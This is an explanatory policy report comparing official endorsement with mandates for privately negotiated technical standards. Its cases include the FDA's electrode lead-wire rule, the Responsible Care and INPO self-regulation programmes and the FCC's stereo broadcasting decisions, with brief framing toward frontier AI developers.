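# Endorsing or mandating industry-negotiated technical standards, and what the choice means for AI

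## What is the difference between endorsing a standard and mandating it?

A technical standard is a written specification for a product, process or test, such as the shape of a plug or the way a laboratory measures leaking current. Governments write some standards, while firms or private standards bodies negotiate many others among themselves. A regulator can endorse or mandate one of these privately negotiated standards. An endorsement is an official statement that the standard is acceptable, but firms remain legally free to meet their duties another way. A mandate legally requires firms to follow the standard itself, with a penalty if they don't.

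How much the choice matters probably depends on the kind of standard. A compatibility standard, such as a plug or a broadcast signal, becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it, so firms have their own reasons to follow it. A safety standard costs the firm that follows it, while much of the benefit goes to other people, so a firm has some reason to become a holdout, one that declines to follow a standard most of its industry has accepted. Regulators have faced the choice in fields from broadcasting to accounting, and now face it with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These developers are negotiating standards for evaluating their models and keeping them safe.

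### One standard, two suppliers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has used both endorsement and mandates on the same family of standards. Electrode lead wires connect a patient's skin to a hospital monitor. Older ones ended in bare metal pins that could fit into wall sockets and power cords. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Establishment of a Performance Standard for Electrode Lead Wires* (1997) reports that 24 infants and children received large shocks from such wires and cables between 1985 and 1994, and that five of them died. In March 1995 the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a private standards body, amended IEC 601-1, its general safety standard for electrical medical equipment. It added subclause 56.3(c), which rules out any lead wire that can make contact with a hazardous voltage.

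Take two suppliers. One redesigns its wires to meet the subclause, and the other keeps selling wires with exposed pins.

Suppose first that the FDA only endorses the standard, which is how it normally handles private device standards. It "recognises" a standard, and a manufacturer may then rely on it or deal with the same safety issue another way, as the agency explains in *Appropriate Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards in Premarket Submissions for Medical Devices* (2018). The supplier with the redesigned wires can file a declaration of conformity, which states that its product meets every requirement of the standard. The declaration usually cuts the paperwork in an application to market the product and may shorten the review. The FDA can still ask for the test data or refuse the product on a point that the standard does not cover. The supplier with exposed pins cannot file a declaration,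 because a declaration allows no deviations from the standard. It has to argue from its own evidence that its wires are safe enough. It would probably lose that argument for this hazard, but the law allows it to try. A supplier is penalised only if it declares conformity falsely, which is a prohibited act and makes the device legally "adulterated".

In 1997 the FDA chose to mandate this one subclause. The supplier that had redesigned its wires could carry on as before. The other supplier's wires became legally adulterated on the day the standard took effect. The exposed pin was enough to make them so, whereas under endorsement it would have taken a false claim by the supplier. Nobody could then make the wires, sell them or use them on patients without a waiver or exemption. The FDA allowed one year for wires used with the ten riskiest types of device and three years for the rest.

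Manufacturers had asked for a milder approach. Medtronic, Bard and 3M wanted regulation based on voluntary standards, the trade newsletter The Gray Sheet reported in *Electrode lead wire reg based on international standards sought by device manufacturers*. Medtronic proposed that suppliers certify their wires to a recognised standard when the FDA reviewed a new device. The FDA rejected a voluntary approach, though it accepted a suggestion to adopt an existing standard in place of its own draft. Its record of the hazard helps explain why it rejected the voluntary approach. Since 1985 it had refused to clear home apnea monitors (which sound an alarm when a baby stops breathing) if they came with unprotected wires, and in 1989 it extended the policy to all apnea monitors. Even so, a 12-day-old baby died by electrocution in a hospital in 1993. The hospital had bought its monitor with protected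 wires, but staff were using a cable from a second manufacturer and electrodes from a third. The FDA's reviews had changed what monitor makers sold but had not stopped other companies from selling unprotected replacement parts.

The mandate still let suppliers choose their own designs, because subclause 56.3(c) is a performance standard, which states a required result and leaves the method open. The FDA expected the market to settle on suitable connector designs. Endorsement gives suppliers more freedom, because they can also ignore the standard.

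### Who writes private standards, and how firms show that they meet them

Underwriters Laboratories, the National Fire Protection Association and the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation had each written or proposed a standard for the same lead-wire hazard as the IEC. Such overlap is unsurprising given how many standards bodies exist. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese writes in *Introduction to Voluntary Codes and Standards* that there are hundreds worldwide, and perhaps thousands. ASTM International, one of the largest, has more than 12,000 standards. The American National Standards Institute, which sets criteria for how other bodies should work, has accredited more than 230 of them in the United States.

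Circular A-119 contains the White House Office of Management and Budget's (OMB's) instructions to federal agencies on private standards. Under its current version (OMB 2016), an organisation counts as a consensus body only if its process is open to interested parties and balanced enough that no single interest dominates. It must also offer documented due process and a route of appeal, and reach consensus, which OMB defines as general agreement and not necessarily unanimity. A consensus standard can therefore pass over a firm's objection, and some of the firms that don't adopt it may have argued against the text and lost.

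Trade associations also write standards, and the FDA can recognise theirs if they meet OMB's criteria, according to *Recognition and Withdrawal of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2020). Small groups of companies write standards too, without an accredited body. In 2006, five payment-card companies founded a council to manage the data-security standard that contracts require shops to meet if they take cards. Coglianese worries that, in all these arrangements, businesses that control a standards body may use it to benefit themselves at the public's expense.

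Conformity assessment is the testing, audit or declaration by which a firm shows that it meets a standard. A supplier can test its own product and declare the result, or it can pay an outside laboratory or certification body to assess it. OMB expresses no general preference between these. The FDA accepts declarations based on in-house tests and, according to its *Division of Standards and Conformity Assessment* page, also runs a voluntary scheme that uses accredited laboratories. How strictly a regulator checks compliance is separate from how much force it gives the standard. A regulator can make a standard compulsory and still accept a firm's own declaration, while a customer can demand an outside certificate for a standard that no law mentions.

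### The range of official treatment

Officials have several options between ignoring a private standard and enforcing it. ASTM's *Adoption, Reference and Use of Standards in the United States* (2016) divides American practice into six categories. The range below merges some of these, adds arrangements ASTM leaves out, and runs roughly from least force to most.

Officials can leave a standard alone. Companies agreed on the Bluetooth radio specification among themselves, and a headphone maker is generally free to use something else. A standard that officials ignore can still acquire legal weight. As the Penn Program on Regulation explains in *A Primer on Voluntary Codes and Standards*, courts may use private standards to judge whether a manufacturer took due care, and businesses write them into contracts.

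A regulator may instead study a voluntary standard and conclude that it makes a rule unnecessary. The US Consumer Product Safety Act requires the Consumer Product Safety Commission to rely on a voluntary standard when following it would adequately reduce the risk and substantial compliance is likely. Firms are still free not to follow the standard, but the regulator now has a reason to count how many do.

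When a regulator recognizes a standard, it uses the standard in its own decisions, as with the FDA's declarations of conformity. ASTM distinguishes standards that an agency accepts as one way of complying from those that serve only as guidelines. If a standard is only a guideline, the agency may still find that a firm following it has broken the general rule.

A safe harbour removes some of that uncertainty by giving legal protection to firms that follow a named standard. Under Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018, a business sued over a data breach has a defence if its security programme reasonably conforms to one of several listed frameworks, including private standards. The EU's nearest equivalent is the presumption of conformity, under which authorities presume that a product meeting an officially referenced standard complies with the law that standard covers, until someone shows otherwise.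 This system applies to medical devices, whose makers can follow the standards to satisfy the EU's general safety requirements but do not have to.

Incorporation by reference makes a private document law by citing it in a regulation, without reprinting it. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration did this with the National Electrical Code, and the FDA did it with subclause 56.3(c) of another private standard. The Penn Program estimates that American regulators have incorporated tens of thousands of private provisions. In a related practice, which ASTM describes as the most common of all, an agency edits a private standard and publishes its own version as a proposed regulation.

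A law that cites a fixed edition of a standard can become outdated when the standard is revised. OMB asks agencies to review incorporated standards every three to five years. Yet the lead-wire rule, *Performance standard* (1997), still cited the 1988 edition of IEC 601-1, with its 1991 and 1995 amendments, in a copy of the Code of Federal Regulations current to February 2026. The FDA's own 2020 guidance refers to a 2005 edition.

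A government goes furthest when it approves all of a private body's rules. Such a body, called a self-regulatory organisation, writes and enforces rules for its industry, sometimes under a public regulator. US securities law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. The Authority writes rules and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves them. Members must follow these rules, including any added after they join, and the Authority can fine or expel those that don't.

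### Two questions that classify a case

The comparison below shows, for each option in the range above, whether the standard binds a firm that never agreed to it and what happens to a firm that departs from it.

| Official treatment | Binds a firm that never agreed? | What follows from departing |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | No | No regulatory penalty, though contracts and lawsuits may matter |
| Relied on instead of a rule | No | Nothing at first; widespread departure may lead to a rule |
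| Recognised as one acceptable method | No | The firm must prove its case another way |
| Safe harbour or presumption | No | The firm loses the legal protection |
| Incorporated by reference as a requirement | Yes | A penalty or exclusion from the market |
| Rules of a body that firms must join | Yes | Discipline, up to expulsion from the trade |

A mandate binds even firms that never agreed to the standard. Without a mandate, a firm can still bind itself by contract. For example, a shop that signs a card-payment contract has to meet the card companies' security standard because it promised to.

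The strength of an endorsement or mandate depends on what happens to firms that depart from the standard. A firm loses little by ignoring an endorsed standard if it can cheaply show another way that it meets the legal requirement, but if doing so would take years, its freedom to depart may mean little in practice. A mandate backed by a trivial fine might change firms' behaviour less than a safe harbour that shields those following the standard from ruinous lawsuits.

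A regulation that incorporates a private standard by reference can make it the only way to comply or one of several, and OMB recommends that agencies consider accepting suitable alternatives. The regulation's wording therefore determines whether a company that doesn't adopt the standard can still comply.

### Official words that mislead

The official name of a procedure is a poor guide to whether it endorses a standard or mandates it. EU Regulation 1606/2002 requires EU companies whose securities trade on a regulated European market to prepare their consolidated accounts under international accounting standards. A private board in London writes those standards, and the European Commission then decides whether to adopt each one into EU law, a step that accountants and officials call endorsement. In this report's terms, that step is a mandate, because an adopted standard binds every company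 within the regulation's scope, including companies that lobbied against it.

Approving a standard can make it mandatory. Once the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves a reliability standard for the electricity grid, the owners and operators it covers can be fined for breaking it. The FDA uses the word differently. During its lead-wire consultation, someone suggested letting companies label conforming products as FDA-approved. The FDA replied that the law forbids such claims and that complying with a mandatory standard is different from having a device approved.

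Some common terms can mislead readers about whether a standard is compulsory. The European Commission long used "mandate" for a request that a standards body write a standard, even when firms were free to ignore the result. In the American phrase "voluntary consensus standard", "voluntary" describes how the standard was developed, and the standard keeps that name even after a regulator makes it compulsory.

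### Why regulators start from private standards

American policy favours private standards as a source of technical rules. Congress wrote this preference into the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, which codified instructions that OMB had been issuing as Circular A-119 since the late 1970s. OMB prefers private standards mainly because the government avoids paying to develop its own and can draw on private-sector engineers. Federal agencies must use voluntary consensus standards in place of ones written specially for government, unless doing so would conflict with the law or be impractical. Using a standard can be impractical for several reasons, including that it would be ineffective or more burdensome than another. An agency that writes its own standard has to report its reasons. The reporting system was still in use when the Department of Energy's *OMB A119 Federal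 Participation Activities* (2026) offered its offices templates for their annual submissions.

This policy concerns who writes a standard and leaves largely open whether the standard is binding. OMB counts a standard as "used" whether an agency puts it into a regulation or a purchasing contract, and it lets each agency set the level of protection. The lead-wire rule was a mandate, yet it fit the preference for private standards because the FDA had dropped its own draft in favor of the IEC's text.

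Under an approach that EU member states adopted in 1985, much EU product legislation sets out essential requirements in general terms and leaves the technical detail to European standards bodies. The European Commission requests a standard, and the bodies write it. If the Commission then publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, products that meet the standard are presumed to meet the essential requirements it covers. Every manufacturer that sells in the EU must meet the essential requirements, but following the standard is normally optional.

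## When do firms follow an agreed standard that nobody enforces?

Some agreed standards need no enforcement. The treaty body that long wrote international telephone standards issued them as non-binding recommendations, and countries followed them because they wanted their networks to connect. By contrast, a chemical company that has promised to cut its pollution can quietly stop and lose very little.

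### Four kinds of agreement

In *Compatibility Standards and the Market for Telecommunications Services*, the economists Besen and Saloner (1988) sorted standards by how much firms want any common standard and how much each firm cares which one the industry picks.

| | Firms care little which standard wins | Firms care a lot which standard wins |
|---|---|---|
| Strong interest in having a common standard | Coordination (parts for early cars) | Conflict (VHS and Beta video recorders) |
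| Weak interest in having one | Public goods (timekeeping) | Private goods (Ashton-Tate's dBase language) |

Firms follow an unenforced standard when none of them gains by breaking it while the others keep it. Besen and Saloner call such an agreement self-enforcing. The early car industry, for example, had many small manufacturers with incompatible parts. All of them stood to gain from common sizes, so many paid to help write the standards. Once firms in this position agree, a firm that departs alone loses access to the parts everyone else uses. Besen and Saloner add that standards bodies tend to describe all their work as this kind of coordination, which leaves out many cases.

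In the public goods case, everyone would welcome a standard, but each firm gains too little to pay for writing one. Governments have often stepped in, as they did with weights and measures. Once the standard is written, the problem is mostly solved, because firms gain nothing by departing from it, just as a business gains nothing by keeping its own calendar.

Agreement is harder to reach when each firm wants its own technology to become the standard, as the makers of VHS and Beta recorders would have. Firms in such a conflict form coalitions, threaten to proceed alone, or offer to license their technology cheaply to firms that accept it as the standard. If the rules require unanimity, any firm can hold out for a larger share of the gains, which may be why standards bodies usually don't require it. A losing firm may still adopt the winner's format if the alternative is to sell nothing. Several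 of the broadcasting disputes in the next section were conflicts of this kind.

In the private goods case, some firms would rather have no standard. Ashton-Tate, whose dBase language had a large share of its market, tried to stop the industry from adopting the language as a standard, since compatible products would have helped its rivals. American computer companies were similarly reluctant to adopt the X.400 electronic mail standard, because it would have let their customers switch suppliers easily. In Europe, though, customers wanted X.400 so much that the same companies apparently had to support it. Customers can therefore pressure a holdout without help from a regulator.

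### Why a safety standard is different

In all four cases, the hard part is reaching agreement. With a safety standard, firms may agree quite easily, because each would like the others to follow it, but then fail to follow it themselves.

In a hypothetical industry of ten firms, following a safety standard costs each firm 10 a year and brings it 4 in benefits, perhaps through fewer accidents on its own premises. Each firm would therefore lose 6 a year by complying, and none would do so without outside pressure.

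An endorsement can add an advantage, *e*, for firms that comply, such as a faster product review or a defence in court. A firm then complies if 4 + *e* is more than 10, so *e* has to exceed 6. A mandate instead adds an expected penalty for firms that don't comply, which is the chance that the regulator catches the firm, *p*, multiplied by the fine, *F*. A firm then complies if *pF* exceeds 6.

| Official treatment | Result if the firm complies | Result if it doesn't | What it does |
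|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement, *e* = 3 | 4 + 3 − 10 = −3 | 0 | Ignores the standard |
| Mandate, *p* = 0.1, *F* = 50 | 4 − 10 = −6 | −5 | Ignores the standard |
| Mandate, *p* = 0.2, *F* = 50 | 4 − 10 = −6 | −10 | Follows the standard |
| Endorsement, *e* = 7 | 4 + 7 − 10 = +1 | 0 | Follows the standard |

The endorsement worth 7 changes what the firm does, while the mandate with a one-in-ten chance of detection does not. Which policy will have more effect depends on whether the endorsement's value, *e*, is larger than the mandate's expected penalty, *pF*. In the FDA's lead-wire rule, *F* was the loss of the whole market for wires with exposed pins.

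The two pressures can also work together. Neither an advantage of 3 nor an expected penalty of 5 is enough alone, but a firm that faces both will comply, because the net cost of complying is 3, which is less than the penalty. This requires the advantage to survive the mandate. A firm that won customers by being safer than its rivals may lose that advantage once the law makes all of them equally safe.

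Compliance costs also differ between firms. A firm that already has most of the required equipment might pay 6 instead of 10, and an endorsement worth 3 would be enough to persuade it. Weak endorsements therefore tend to attract the firms that needed to change least. The example also leaves out managers who obey a law simply because it is the law, which is a reason to expect somewhat more compliance with a mandate than *pF* alone predicts.

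### When the benefit grows with adoption

Now suppose the ten firms are considering a compatibility standard, and each firm that adopts it is worth 1 to every other adopter. If *n* other firms have adopted the standard, a firm that joins gains 4 + *n* and pays 10, so it will join if at least seven others have.

This industry can settle with either no firms or all ten using the standard. No firm will adopt it first, but once all ten have adopted it, each is better off by 3 (4 + 9 − 10) and none wants to leave. An endorsement with *e* = 3 reduces the number of other adopters a firm needs from seven to four. Even an endorsement that carries no advantage can work if it convinces each firm that most of the others are about to adopt. A mandate with *pF* = 10 would make every firm adopt at once, and all of them would keep using the standard if the government later repealed the mandate.

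The same numbers give a different result for a safety standard. Suppose that each firm's compliance is again worth 1 to each of the others, but because it improves the public's opinion of the whole industry. If all ten comply, each is still better off by 3. But a firm that stops complying keeps the 9 from the others' efforts and no longer pays the 10, so it ends up with 9 instead of 3. Every firm would therefore vote for the standard even though each would do better by ignoring it. Complying leaves a firm 6 worse off than not complying, however many others comply, so firms would gradually stop complying if the government repealed a mandate.

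Only firms that adopt a compatibility standard benefit from the shared network, but a firm with poor safety practices can still benefit from its industry's good reputation. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) lists this kind of free riding among the main problems of self-regulation. He also lists adverse selection, in which poor performers join a programme to hide their records, and moral hazard, in which members make less effort because outsiders cannot see what they do.

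### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry is a good test because its companies agreed on a safety and environmental code but barely enforced it. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, created the programme, called Responsible Care, in October 1989. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so the accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands, damaged the reputation of them all. Nash found that trade associations impose environmental codes mainly in industries that the public distrusts or thinks unsafe.

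Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. They required each firm to keep reducing its waste but did not say by how much, so a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the grades. The association's policy was to expel firms that persistently ignored the programme, but in its first decade it expelled nobody for this. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limits how far competitors can punish one another.

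King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* tested whether programme members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies, using emissions reports that plants must file with the US Environmental Protection Agency. The data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of these firms belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

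King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because simply adding up the pounds emitted would have been misleading. A pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

Firms that were dirtier than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to belong, as were large and well-known firms. From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap in yearly improvement was 0.045 on the study's scale, about a ninth of a standard deviation. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, members still improved more slowly, but the gap was no longer statistically significant. That comparison depends on the few firms that joined or left during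 the period, so it could easily miss an effect. Members may also have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully. The study is good evidence that membership did not speed up improvement, but weak evidence that it slowed it.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Improvement sped up after 1990, but almost entirely among firms outside Responsible Care. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards non-members.

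Later work supports the main finding on pollution. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, using statistical methods meant to correct for firms choosing whether to join. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so members were roughly four years behind equivalent non-members.

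The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3%. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both estimates point to fewer accidents, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

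The worked example suggests why Responsible Care might have reduced accidents but not pollution. An explosion damages the company's own plant and stops production, so the company gets much of the benefit of preventing one. Lower routine emissions mostly benefit people outside the plant. An unenforced programme can still help its members by teaching them how to do things they already have reason to do, and Responsible Care held many workshops for this purpose.

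From 2005 the programme required members to obtain certification from an outside auditor. If poor checking had been the main weakness, performance should have improved. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared members with non-members before and after the change, using 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied emissions from 821 plants over the same years and could not detect an average effect either. An audit makes it more likely that someone will notice a failure, but this changes little if the firm loses nothing as a result. In the example's terms, certification raised *p* but may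 have left *F* close to zero.

Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that federal workplace-safety inspectors made fewer planned visits to members' plants and may have been more lenient on those visits. This is an example of the advantage *e*, but firms seem to have received it simply for belonging to the programme. Such an advantage gives firms a reason to join, but it gives them a reason to improve only if they would lose it by performing badly.

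Members may have gained in reputation too. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to other companies after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. The industry may therefore have got some of the protection it wanted without members cleaning up faster than non-members.

The programme still exists. The trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, reports in *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) that its members have cut sulphur oxide emissions per unit of output by 39% since 2017 and hazardous air pollutants by 6%. Figures for members alone don't show whether the programme caused these cuts, because non-members may have improved just as much, as they did in the 1990s.

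### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear utilities faced a similar threat to their shared reputation and built a much stricter programme. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% that year, according to the management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj in Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that meeting the government's rules was not enough, and told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. That December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

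*NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (GAO, 1991) describes INPO's methods. GAO, then the General Accounting Office, audits federal agencies for Congress, and the NRC, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, licenses and inspects nuclear plants. About once every 17 months, INPO sent a team to each plant to rate how well it met INPO's objectives, which went beyond the NRC's legal minimum. INPO also studied accidents and equipment failures at individual plants and warned the other utilities about any that might happen elsewhere. It had no legal authority over its members and relied on peer pressure and shared experience.

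INPO's inspection reports also went to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a utility-sponsored insurer that covered damage to plants and part of the cost of replacement electricity when a reactor was out of action. An insurer with these reports can charge a badly run plant more or decline to cover it. Devanney, a blogger who admires INPO and has little respect for the NRC, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He adds that utilities were in effect insuring one another under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on liability for nuclear accidents, so each had a financial stake in how the others ran their reactors. Responsible Care gave its members no comparable financial reason to watch one another.

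The NRC backed this system with its power to fine a utility or close its plant. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member, and that in one of these cases the NRC inspected the plant and ordered a shutdown. These cases were exceptional. Under the rules GAO described, NRC inspectors stationed at a plant had to read INPO's reports but could not keep copies or base regulatory action on them. They also had to check that the utility had reported any significant safety problem to the NRC. A utility could therefore speak fairly openly to INPO, knowing that a serious problem would reach the NRC anyway. Bhardwaj recommends a similar arrangement to AI developers, in which the companies inspect one another and the state acts as "a background enforcer".

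In *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth account of how nuclear safety changed after Three Mile Island, Rees judged the industry's self-regulation a surprising success. NRC staff told GAO that INPO's inspections were similar to the NRC's own special inspections of plant management but more comprehensive. The NRC carried out ten of these special inspections in 1981, then cut them to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar work. This is useful testimony about the quality of INPO's inspections, but it doesn't measure their effect on accidents.

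That effect is hard to isolate because INPO inspected every American plant, leaving no outside group like the hundreds of chemical firms that King and Lenox could compare with Responsible Care's members. The NRC was also carrying out thousands of inspections a year, which could explain any improvement. Devanney gives the credit to INPO's experienced inspectors and very little to the NRC, but King and Lenox think INPO may have succeeded because the NRC could punish members that shirked. The record fits both accounts because both bodies were present throughout.

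Other features of the industry may have mattered as much as any threat. Few companies ran reactors, so each could watch the others, and government regulation had reduced competition between them. A utility also loses money whenever a reactor stops unexpectedly, so it has its own reason to learn from breakdowns at other plants. In the worked example, this incentive would raise the private benefit above 4 and reduce the outside pressure needed.

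Inspections also missed risks. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, a series of equipment failures and operator errors disabled a system that supplied water to the reactor's cooling equipment. The NRC had carried out one of its special management inspections there in the summer of 1984 without detecting the risk. It responded by replacing these inspections with detailed examinations of the equipment itself. INPO's evaluations resembled the NRC's failed management inspections, though GAO does not report what INPO had found at Davis-Besse.

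In 2010, three decades after INPO's founding, the NRC launched 14 special inspections after troubling events, faulty safety equipment and security lapses. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), which is critical of the industry's safety record, calls these events near-misses and blames plant owners for many of them. Serious problems therefore continued under INPO, but the count doesn't show whether there would have been more without it.

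INPO's confidentiality makes the question harder to answer. INPO officials told GAO that utilities would become defensive and less candid if the public could read the evaluations, which is plausible. But the public also learned less as a result. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the utilities privately. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices anyway. Chemical companies, by contrast, had to report their emissions publicly whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care. King and Lenox needed those reports to discover that members were improving no faster than non-members.

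## What happened to compatibility standards that were endorsed, mandated or left alone?

A compatibility standard should need little official force once firms expect their rivals to adopt it. US broadcasting allows a rough test. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio and television stations, took a different approach to each of three similar stereo sound technologies. In 1961 it required a single system for FM radio. In 1982 it let AM stations use any stereo system they liked. In 1984 it gave television stations the same freedom, but protected the system that the industry had chosen.

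A stereo station combines the left and right channels into one signal, and the listener's set has to separate them by the same method. A station therefore gains little from stereo equipment unless many of its listeners own matching sets, and people have little reason to buy those sets until stations use that method.

### FM stereo

American manufacturers went to the FCC without agreeing on an FM stereo system. Their trade body, the Electronic Industries Association, had set up a committee to recommend national standards, but the committee submitted seven candidates and the manufacturer Philco added an eighth. According to the FCC's *Report and Order* (1961), the committee tested six of the eight on the air while the FCC observed. Companies withdrew two systems. The FCC rejected two more because they lost the separation between left and right on high notes, and a British system because long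 notes became mono.

That left a system from Crosby-Teletronics and a nearly identical pair from Zenith and General Electric. They differed mainly in who could hear the station clearly. The FCC estimated that a 20-kilowatt station broadcasting in mono gave people with a good tuner clear reception across 25,400 square miles. For people with mono radios, that area would shrink to 20,650 square miles if the station switched to Crosby's stereo system, and to 24,400 if it switched to the Zenith and General Electric system. Crosby's system was better for people who bought stereo sets, covering 15,850 square miles against 11,700. But it left no room in the signal for background music and similar side services, which more than 250 stations had permission to offer.

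The FCC chose the Zenith and General Electric system, mainly to protect people who already owned radios. More than 2,500 members of the public had written in, most after trade-press articles urged readers to support one system, but the FCC declined to treat the letters as votes. The companies behind the leading systems had promised to license their patents to any responsible firm at reasonable royalties, so the decision did not exclude other manufacturers.

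This was a limited mandate. No station had to broadcast in stereo, but any station that did had to use the required system.

FM stations could start broadcasting in stereo in June 1961. In a National Association of Broadcasters survey that year, 185 FM stations planned to do so, 140 did not and 32 were undecided, U.S. Radio (1961) reported. By the autumn of 1964 nearly a quarter of all FM stations were broadcasting in stereo for at least part of the day, and manufacturers had sold millions of stereo receivers, according to Salak's *The Development and Growth of FM Stereophonic Broadcasting* (1965). By 1977, the FCC said, a large majority of FM stations broadcast in stereo.

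### AM stereo

The FCC also considered AM stereo in 1961 and rejected it. It reconsidered in 1977, when AM stations were losing listeners to FM and many saw stereo as a way to compete. Five companies offered systems: Belar, Harris, Kahn, Magnavox and Motorola. Each system worked with existing mono radios, but a stereo radio built for one could not decode the others.

Every manufacturer of AM stereo systems except Kahn asked the FCC for a single official standard. In April 1980 the FCC picked Magnavox's system by four votes to two. Rival manufacturers objected, and the FCC's own technical office told the commissioners that the choice was "not wholly defensible" (Huff 1988, *FCC Policy and AM Stereo*). The FCC withdrew the decision within four months and reopened the question. In March 1982 it approved any system that met minimal standards to prevent interference.

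Besen and Saloner report that the National Association of Broadcasters declined to adopt an industry standard for AM stereo because it feared antitrust liability unless it first went through costly procedures to show that it was being fair. American courts generally protect companies that jointly lobby the government for a standard, so asking the FCC to choose one was legally safer for broadcasters than choosing one themselves.

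The companies also used the FCC against each other after it left the choice to the market. Some of Harris's competitors persuaded it to revoke its approval of Harris's equipment, and stations that had bought the equipment had to stop broadcasting in stereo for a time. Harris later gave up, and its stations switched to Motorola's system, C-Quam. *AM Stereo and the FCC* (Braun, 1994) describes these events. Braun was promotion director at a station that had bought Harris's system, and he had to promote AM stereo to listeners while competing stations nearby used incompatible systems or none.

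In January 1988 the FCC again declined to set a stereo standard. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that 442 of about 4,900 stations were using C-Quam at that point and more than 100 were using Kahn's system. Together these made up about 11% of stations. Supporters of a single standard told the newspaper that stations feared buying the wrong system, and that manufacturers held back because few stations broadcast in stereo.

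In 1992 Congress ordered the FCC to adopt one AM stereo standard within a year, and in November 1993 the FCC chose C-Quam. The market had largely settled on C-Quam by then. When the FCC proposed the rule, 591 stations used C-Quam, 37 used Harris's system and fewer than 20 used Kahn's, according to the FCC's history of AM stereo. Twenty-six manufacturers made radios with C-Quam and none made them for Kahn's system. More than nine in ten stereo stations therefore used C-Quam before it became compulsory, but most AM stations had never adopted stereo. Braun cites a trade-association estimate that about 16% had done so after nearly a decade, somewhat higher than the FCC's count implies.

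The mandate mattered most to the few stations that had chosen the losing system. The FCC's *Supplemental Order* (1994) answers 20 comments that the agency had overlooked, all opposing C-Quam. The co-owner and the chief engineer of one station, WEUP, complained that they would have to re-engineer its antennas. The FCC replied that the public benefit of a single system outweighed the cost to a small number of stations. Other critics argued that too few people used C-Quam to make it the market's choice. The FCC thought twelve years of open competition had produced enough convergence to justify the decision. It let stations keep using Kahn's equipment for a form of mono broadcasting, as long as both channels carried the same programme.

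### Stereo television

Unlike the AM radio industry, television manufacturers and broadcasters agreed on a stereo system first. The Electronic Industries Association's Broadcast Television Systems Committee compared three ways of transmitting stereo sound and three ways of reducing its noise. In December 1983 the industry chose Zenith's transmission system and dbx's noise reduction, and the combination became known as BTSC, after the committee.

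Many broadcasters and manufacturers asked the FCC to make BTSC the national standard, citing AM stereo as a warning of what might happen otherwise. Companies whose systems had lost to BTSC claimed theirs were better, and two others wanted the rules to leave room for digital methods. In its order, published in the Federal Register (1984), the FCC praised the industry's work but refused to ban other systems, because it did not want early choices to hold back later technology.

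Instead, the FCC reserved a frequency for the BTSC system. A BTSC broadcast includes a faint pilot tone at 15,734 hertz, the rate at which American television sets of the time drew the lines of the picture. A BTSC set switches on its stereo decoder when it detects the tone and otherwise plays mono sound. The FCC allowed stations to use this tone only if they followed the BTSC system in full, with an exception for some existing pay-television systems. A station using another stereo system could put a pilot tone at a higher frequency, but it had to keep nearly all of its signal out of a 40-hertz band around 15,734 hertz.

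If a station had chosen one of the losing systems, a BTSC set would have played its programmes in mono, because the set's stereo decoder would not have switched on. The mono sound would have been complete, since the FCC required every system to send the left and right channels added together in the ordinary sound channel. Without the rule that kept other systems from triggering the BTSC decoder, it might have switched on for the rival signal and produced garbled sound. Manufacturers could therefore sell BTSC sets knowing that other systems would not make them malfunction, and a station that chose BTSC could expect viewers to own those sets.

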